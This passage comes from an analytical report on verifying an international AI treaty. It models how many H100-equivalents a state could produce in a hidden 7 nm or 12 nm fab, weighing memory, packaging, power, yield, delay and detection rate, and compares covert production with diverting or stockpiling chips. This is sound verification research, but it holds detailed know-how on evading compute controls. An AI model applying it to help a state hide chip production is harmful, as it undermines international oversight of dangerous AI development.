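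Those handicaps matter less if the state can transfer a working process and trained staff from an open 7 nm fab, as China could from SMIC. A state without such a fab would have to develop the process on the hidden line, and slow learning would hurt most during that work. For that state, a larger line at an older node looks better, since it would start with fewer faults and process more wafers, which would help engineers find those faults.

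### Memory and packaging

An older processor still needs high-bandwidth memory to reach its rated performance on large AI models. Patel and colleagues expected memory to limit Huawei's output. They estimated in 2025 that China had obtained 13 million stacks from abroad, including 7 million from Samsung in the month between the announcement of American controls and their enforcement. At eight stacks each, the 13 million were enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or about 1 million H100e at the performance DeepSeek measured. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign memory by the end of 2025.

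Domestic production has been slow to replace it. Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 910Cs. In late November, no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own from a source it had not named (Downing 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). That forecast, which seemed modest when it was published, now looks too high.

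Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported in October that CXMT planned to make HBM3E, an advanced version of HBM, even though as few as 20% of its chips were usable. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, gives a range of 20–30%, against about 70% at the South Korean firm SK Hynix. CXMT would therefore need 2.3–3.5 times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of working chips. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, links the decision to a memory shortage in China and restrictions on importing equipment. CXMT has these low yields despite operating openly and with state backing, so a hidden memory plant would probably do worse.

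Copying the V100 exactly would make the memory shortage worse. The V100 has four memory stacks and 0.126 H100e of processing power, or 32 stacks per H100e. The 910C has four stacks per die, or 12.5 per H100e. A designer could cut the V100's figure to 16 by giving each die two stacks, but that is still more than the 910C. The state could also use the ordinary memory found in graphics cards and phones. Patel and colleagues consider it too slow for the leading language models, so an H100e made this way would be worth less than its processor rating suggests.

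Packaging is less likely to be the limit. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese packaging firms such as JCET and Tongfu are already building capacity for stacked memory, and older bonding machines can do the work more slowly without adding much to the cost. Most of SMEE's lithography machine sales have also been for packaging. However, an older node would need many more packages, about eight per H100e for the V100 compared with fewer than two for the 910C.

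The V100 package has five main parts, compared with ten in the 910C. If each part has the 97.2% success rate inferred earlier for the 910C, 87% of V100 packages would work, compared with 75% of 910C packages. Each wafer would then provide 4.1 H100e at 12 nm and 3.8 at 7 nm. This reverses the order of the original comparison, but the difference is well within the uncertainty about yield.

At either node, each memory or packaging plant is another place where inspectors or informants could discover the project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it very difficult to build a chip supply chain covertly, and suggests that international regulations with whistleblower programmes might be enough to detect one. Memory stockpiled before the treaty would remove the need for one of these plants, but it would also limit how many chips the state could make.

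### Finding the scarcest input

The formula at the start of this section combines these limits. Suppose a state has a hidden cleanroom, two foreign DUV machines each making 100,000 passes a month, a stockpile of 1 million memory stacks and 100 MW of hidden data centre power. The table shows the computing capacity each would allow after one year of production, assuming yields of 20% at 7 nm and 60% at 12 nm and no packaging losses.

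| Input | 7 nm (H100e) | 12 nm (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanroom for 3,100 wafer starts a month at 7 nm or 5,000 at 12 nm | 190,000 | 286,000 |
| 2.4 million lithography passes | 351,000 | 762,000 |
| 1 million memory stacks | 80,000 | 31,500, or 63,000 with two per die |
| 100 MW of data centre power | 56,000 | 29,000 |

The 12 nm fab could make more processors, but the state would not have enough power to run them all. Power would limit it to 29,000 H100e, compared with 56,000 at 7 nm. If the state only stockpiled chips, memory would be the limit instead, and the 7 nm fab would still provide more computing capacity, at 80,000 H100e compared with 31,500–63,000. The 12 nm fab is the better choice only if the state has much more memory and power than this, or has to rely on slow domestic lithography machines.

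With these supplies, a smaller 7 nm fab would be as useful as the full one. About 920 wafer starts a month would use up the power in a year, and 1,300 would use up the memory. An analyst who knows how much memory a state has stockpiled can therefore set an upper limit on the useful size of its hidden fab without knowing anything about the building.

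## Turning the penalties into a breakout estimate

If a hidden fab with 1,000 wafer starts a month opened after three years and had a yield of 40%, it would make an average of about 166,500 H100e before anyone discovered it. If hiding it added two years and halved the yield, the average would fall to about 46,000. Both figures depend on an assumed chance of discovery, which affects them more than yield or delay does.

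### Open breakout and secret production

In debates about nuclear weapons, breakout time usually means how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium or plutonium for one bomb, not counting the work of building the bomb. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that monitors focus on the material because the plants that make it are large and observable, while a state can assemble a weapon in small laboratories. An AI treaty would focus on chips for much the same reason.

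The comparison with nuclear breakout is limited because the computing needed for dangerous AI falls as algorithms improve, whereas a bomb needs a roughly fixed amount of material. Chips also wear out, while uranium keeps almost indefinitely.

Allison and Herzog distinguish "sprinting", in which a state races openly for a bomb, from "hiding". A state sprinting for AI chips would leave the treaty and use its declared data centres and fabs. An open 7 nm fab with 50,000 wafer starts a month and a 20% yield would make about 256,000 H100e a month before packaging losses, more than any small hidden fab could make. If the fab had been making something else, the first chips could take eight months. An open breakout avoids the concealment penalty, but rivals would know about it at once and could respond.

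The risk of an open breakout is one reason *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. A state could join the agreement, build up a chip supply chain and then withdraw. Chips typically last only a few years, but the plants could keep making new ones for much longer.

Secret production is slower but gives rivals no warning. Its breakout time is:

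Breakout time = delay before production + quantity needed ÷ yearly output

A state could also combine the two by making chips in secret and leaving the treaty once it had enough. Allison and Herzog note that states hiding a nuclear programme may start to sprint if they fear exposure, so discovery would not necessarily end chip production.

### Expected output before discovery

Suppose that a project which is still secret always has the same chance of discovery per unit of time, λ. The chance that it stays secret for t years is exp(−λt). If the fab opens after T years and then makes R H100e a year until someone discovers it, its expected output is the sum of its output at each moment, weighted by the chance that it is still secret:

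Expected output = ∫ R × exp(−λt) dt, from t = T onwards = R × exp(−λT) ÷ λ

Here exp(−λT) is the chance that the fab opens at all, and 1 ÷ λ is the average number of years it then runs.

The 7 nm die used earlier gives 25.6 H100e per wafer if every die works. At a yield of 40%, 12,000 wafers a year provide 122,880 H100e. With a detection rate of 0.3 a year, which means a 26% chance of discovery in any one year, and a delay of three years:

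122,880 × exp(−0.3 × 3) ÷ 0.3 = 166,500 H100e

With a 20% yield and a five-year delay:

61,440 × exp(−0.3 × 5) ÷ 0.3 = 45,700 H100e

The wafer starts, yields, delays and detection rate are all assumptions. Three years is the earlier schedule for an open fab, and five years is the schedule for an underground one. Halving the yield is close to the worst case estimated for large dies underground. The first result is for a secret fab with no added delay or lost yield, and the second includes heavy penalties for both. If the state's open fabs had a yield of only 20%, as CSIS reported for SMIC, both results would be half as large.

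The detection rate is based on little evidence. If each person involved has a one in 10,000 chance per year of exposing the project, as assumed earlier, 3,000 people would produce a rate of about 0.3 per year. Iran declared Fordow 27–44 months after work began, which would imply a rate of 0.27–0.44, but one case is weak evidence, and plants that nobody found are missing from the record.

The next table varies the detection rate, yield and delay.

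| Detection rate per year | 40% yield, 3 years | 20% yield, 3 years | 40% yield, 5 years | 20% yield, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 910,000 | 455,000 | 745,000 | 373,000 |
| 0.3 | 166,500 | 83,000 | 91,000 | 46,000 |
| 0.5 | 55,000 | 27,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

Halving the yield always halves the output, but the effect of delay depends on how good the inspectors are. Two extra years reduce expected output by 18% at a detection rate of 0.1 and by 63% at 0.5. At a rate of about 0.35, they reduce it as much as halving the yield does.

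These averages hide a wide spread. In the 40%, three-year case with a detection rate of 0.3, there is a 59% chance that someone discovers the fab before it makes a single chip. If it does open, it makes about 410,000 H100e on average. Often the more useful figure is the chance of reaching a particular quantity:

Chance of success = exp(−λ × breakout time)

For 100,000 H100e, the breakout time is 3.8 years in the favourable case, with a 32% chance of success, and 6.6 years in the unfavourable case, with a 14% chance.

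Several refinements would each change the expected total of 166,500 H100e. If output rises steadily over the first two years instead of starting at full capacity, the total falls by 25%. If only 75% of chips survive packaging, it falls to 125,000. Counting only chips made within ten years of the decision reduces the original total to 146,000. If the fab kept running for six months after its discovery while governments argued about what to do, it would make another 25,000 H100e on average.

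### Why a constant detection rate can mislead

The risk of discovery probably changes over the life of a project. Digging and tool purchases expose it in the early years, while power use, deliveries and staff turnover matter more once the fab is running. An analyst can use one rate for construction and another for production:

Expected output = R × exp(−construction rate × T) ÷ production rate

Detection can also improve suddenly. Allison and Herzog find that nuclear monitoring has tended to jump forward after a crisis, as it did after inspectors discovered Iraq's hidden programme. Suppose the detection rate is 0.1 for the first four years and 0.6 afterwards. The fab with a 40% yield and a three-year delay makes 224,000 H100e on average, and the one with a 20% yield and a five-year delay makes 38,000. The ratio between them rises from 3.6 to almost six because the slower fab opens only after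 monitoring has improved.

Uncertainty about the rate matters even more. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the average output in the favourable case is about 483,000 H100e, halfway between 910,000 and 55,000. Using the average rate of 0.3 would give only 166,500. Counting only the first ten years narrows the gap, to 256,000 against 146,000. A small chance that inspectors are bad at finding fabs can dominate the estimate, so the analyst should calculate the output for each plausible rate and then average the results.

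The detection rate also depends on the project's size. Doubling the fab to 2,000 wafer starts a month would double R, but it would also involve more people, tools and power. If the detection rate rose from 0.3 to 0.4 as a result, expected output would increase by only 11%, to 185,000 H100e. If it rose to 0.5, expected output would fall to 110,000 H100e, less than the smaller fab's.

### How many chips would be enough?

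The dangerous quantity depends partly on what a treaty prohibits. Koopmanschap and Barten collect the limits in four proposals. The strictest is *An International Agreement*, which would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor computing capacity above that of 16 H100s. Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the training limit at 10^25 operations. The other two proposals would set it at 10^27 and also cap computing speed, at 10^19 operations per second in Miotti and colleagues' proposal and 10^20 in Aguirre's.

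Assuming it runs at 40% of its rated speed, an H100e performs about 1.25 × 10^22 operations a year. The table converts the limits into numbers of chips, based on a one-year training run. The breakout times count only the time until the state has made the chips, so they leave out packaging and training.

| Limit | H100e needed | Breakout time, 40% yield and 3-year delay | Breakout time, 20% yield and 5-year delay |
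|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 80 | 3.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 10^25 operations | 800 | 3.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 10^27 operations | 80,000 | 3.7 years | 6.3 years |
| 10^19 operations per second | 10,100 | 3.1 years | 5.2 years |
| 10^20 operations per second | 101,000 | 3.8 years | 6.6 years |

At the lower limits, yield hardly matters. Making 80 H100e would take eight wafers at a 40% yield or 16 at 20%, so the delay before production makes up almost all of the breakout time. But a state that needed only 80 H100e would have little reason to build a fab, because it could keep back a few servers instead. A hidden fab makes most sense for quantities of chips that are too large to divert but small enough to make within a few years.

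These treaty limits may be well below what is dangerous. A stock of chips also gives its owner less advantage when everyone else has far more. In a discussion of *AI 2040: Plan A*, its scenario for a US–Chinese agreement, the AI Futures Project argues that a covert project with 100,000 AI chips would gain little because legal projects would have vastly more computing power. If governments had instead dismantled the chip supply chain, the same 100,000 chips might be enough to reach superintelligence first, after years of secret work on better algorithms.

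### Could a state hide a fab at all?

Koopmanschap and Barten think covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today and expect this to hold for the next few years. Once computing needs fall far enough to make such fabs feasible, tracking declared chips would still work, but controls on fabs would weaken. They therefore recommend tracking chipmaking equipment too.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) is also sceptical about a covert chip supply chain, partly because only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and a state would struggle to build advanced chip production without them. Monitors could check where these people work. If a hidden fab needed 120 experienced engineers, as assumed earlier, their absence from such a small group would be easy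 to notice. However, the workforce estimate seems low for a country with many older fabs, and Scher and Thiergart do not calculate a detection rate.

Neither paper rules out the fab modelled here. It would make 7 nm chips without EUV machines, and each die would be about a third as powerful as an H100. These chips would be well behind the frontier, but several older chips can often do the work of one newer one if the state has enough memory and power. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a violator needs frontier chips or only a large amount of computing. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that nobody could fully rule out a hidden data centre of 10,000–100,000 H100e. The fab could fill one at the top of that range in 10–20 months.

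An analyst who doubts that the fab would ever work can add a probability of technical success:

Expected output = chance of success × R × exp(−λT) ÷ λ

If the fab has a 30% chance of working, the expected value of the favourable case falls from 166,500 H100e to 50,000. Applying this probability separately is better than lowering the yield to express the same doubt, because a fab that fails completely is different from one that works badly. The probability should be much higher for a state with a working 7 nm process than for one with no chip industry.

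### Diverting chips or making them

A state that already has many AI chips would usually get a dangerous quantity sooner by hiding some of them than by building a hidden fab. In one branch of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e, compared with about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. The modelled fab would need four to eight years of production to make 500,000, after the three to five years before it opened. Diverted chips also come with their memory and packaging, which a state with a hidden fab would have to obtain separately.

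The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains its reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He thinks new production would be easy to control, because the few companies that design AI chips and the few factories that make them are all in the United States, China or countries under their influence. Finding existing chips is slightly harder. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of them, using sales records and the visibility of large data centres. It calculates that a state that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

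The percentage is ambiguous because *Introducing Plan A* applies it both to all existing chips and to China's chips alone. If the world had 200 million H100e and China had a tenth of them, 1.5% would be 3 million of the world's chips or 300,000 of China's. The fab would need at least 24 years to make 3 million, but only two and a half to five years to make 300,000.

Critics doubt that governments would know the total accurately enough. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that each side would have to trust the other's initial declaration of its computing capacity, the inspectors, and their equipment. This is a good objection to any precise figure for hidden chips, because an error of one percentage point in the initial count would equal more than a decade of the fab's output.

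Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. There is evidence for nearly 300,000 in indictments and press investigations alone. The smugglers evaded American export controls, but nobody was inspecting Chinese data centres for the chips, so this is better evidence that a state can acquire chips than that it can hide them from a treaty agency. Koopmanschap and Barten put a rough upper limit of about a million chips on the largest hidden cluster, based on how many of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips nobody could trace to an owner.

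Chips bought legally before a treaty could be just as important. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP, describes orders by three Chinese firms for more than 1.3 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with export controls. At roughly 0.15 H100e per chip, these orders come to about 195,000 H100e, more than the modelled fab would make on average in the favourable case.

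Diversion works best around the time a treaty begins, before inspectors have counted the chips. Under a long treaty, the hidden stock shrinks as chips fail. A critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion thought most AI chips break after about five years of use. The next table assumes that the state uses the chips continuously and that they fail at a constant rate of 0.2 a year, which gives an average life of five years.

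| Years after the decision | Working H100e, 500,000 diverted | Working H100e, fab with 40% yield and 3-year delay | Working H100e, fab with 20% yield and 5-year delay | Chance fab is still secret (λ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 184,000 | 203,000 | 0 | 22% |
| 10 | 68,000 | 463,000 | 194,000 | 5% |
| 15 | 25,000 | 559,000 | 266,000 | 1% |

If nobody discovers it, even the slow fab has more working chips than the diverted stock after a little over seven years. But its chance of staying secret that long is only 11% at a detection rate of 0.3 per year, and 48% at a rate of 0.1. A hidden fab is therefore the better option only if the treaty lasts a long time and the inspectors are weak, or if the inspectors counted existing chips so well that the state could divert very few. If the state diverted 1.5 million H100e instead of 500,000, the slow fab would take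 about ten years to catch up.

Chips stored unused would last longer than chips in use, so the table overstates the advantage of a fab over a stockpile. Stored chips would still become outdated. IFP finds that earlier generations of AI chips were used to train frontier models for roughly four years. A treaty that slowed chip development would extend that period, and wear would then matter more than obsolescence.

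A state could also divert chips and use a covert fab to replace the ones it loses. To keep a diverted stock of 500,000 H100e from shrinking, it would need about 100,000 new H100e a year. The fab could make that many at a yield of 40%, but at 20% it would replace only about three-fifths of the losses.

The treaty might not last long enough for this to matter. Friedman cites the AI Futures Project's estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk is constant over time, it is a rate of 0.065 a year, which implies a 28% chance that the treaty would fail before a fab with a five-year delay opened. The state could then build openly, and most of what it had spent on secrecy would be wasted. The critic who raised the problem of chip wear wanted governments to destroy fabs, EUV machines and many existing chips, and guessed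 that rebuilding the supply chain and training frontier AI again would take 10–20 years. Destroying all this would thus make an open breakout take much longer, but it would also make each hidden chip more valuable.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count one penalty twice. Suppose a hidden fab learns slowly, and its engineers spend two extra years raising the yield to 40%. The right inputs are a 40% yield and a five-year delay, which give 91,000 H100e. Combining the five-year delay with a 20% yield would wrongly halve the estimate to 46,000. Packaging losses are also counted twice if the analyst lowers the yield to allow for them and then applies a packaging factor.

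A bad baseline can cause an error almost as large. At 0.11 defects per cm², TSMC's yield for a 6.65 cm² die would be 48%, against the 20% reported for SMIC. SMIC's 20% already includes the effects of sanctions and inexperience. If hiding the fab took away another 30% of its working dies, the yield would be 14% and the expected output after a five-year delay would be 32,000 H100e. An analyst who instead allowed for concealment by multiplying the 20% by the ratio of SMIC's yield to TSMC's would count sanctions and inexperience twice, and would get a yield of about 8% and an expected output of 19,000 H100e.

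Cost is not in the breakout formula, and it affects the result only if it limits the fab's size or makes the state less willing to build it. Some estimates instead treat a high cost as if it made a project impossible. On the earlier figures, the modelled fab would cost at most about $2.4 billion even if hiding it doubled the price, so a shortage of tools or engineers is more likely to limit the project than a shortage of money.

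Ignoring work done before the treaty is the opposite mistake. If an underground site, tools and cleared staff were already in place, the delay would be 26 months instead of five years, as in the earlier schedule. At a 20% yield and a detection rate of 0.3, expected output would rise from 46,000 H100e to 107,000. A fab that was already running in secret when the treaty began would make about 205,000.
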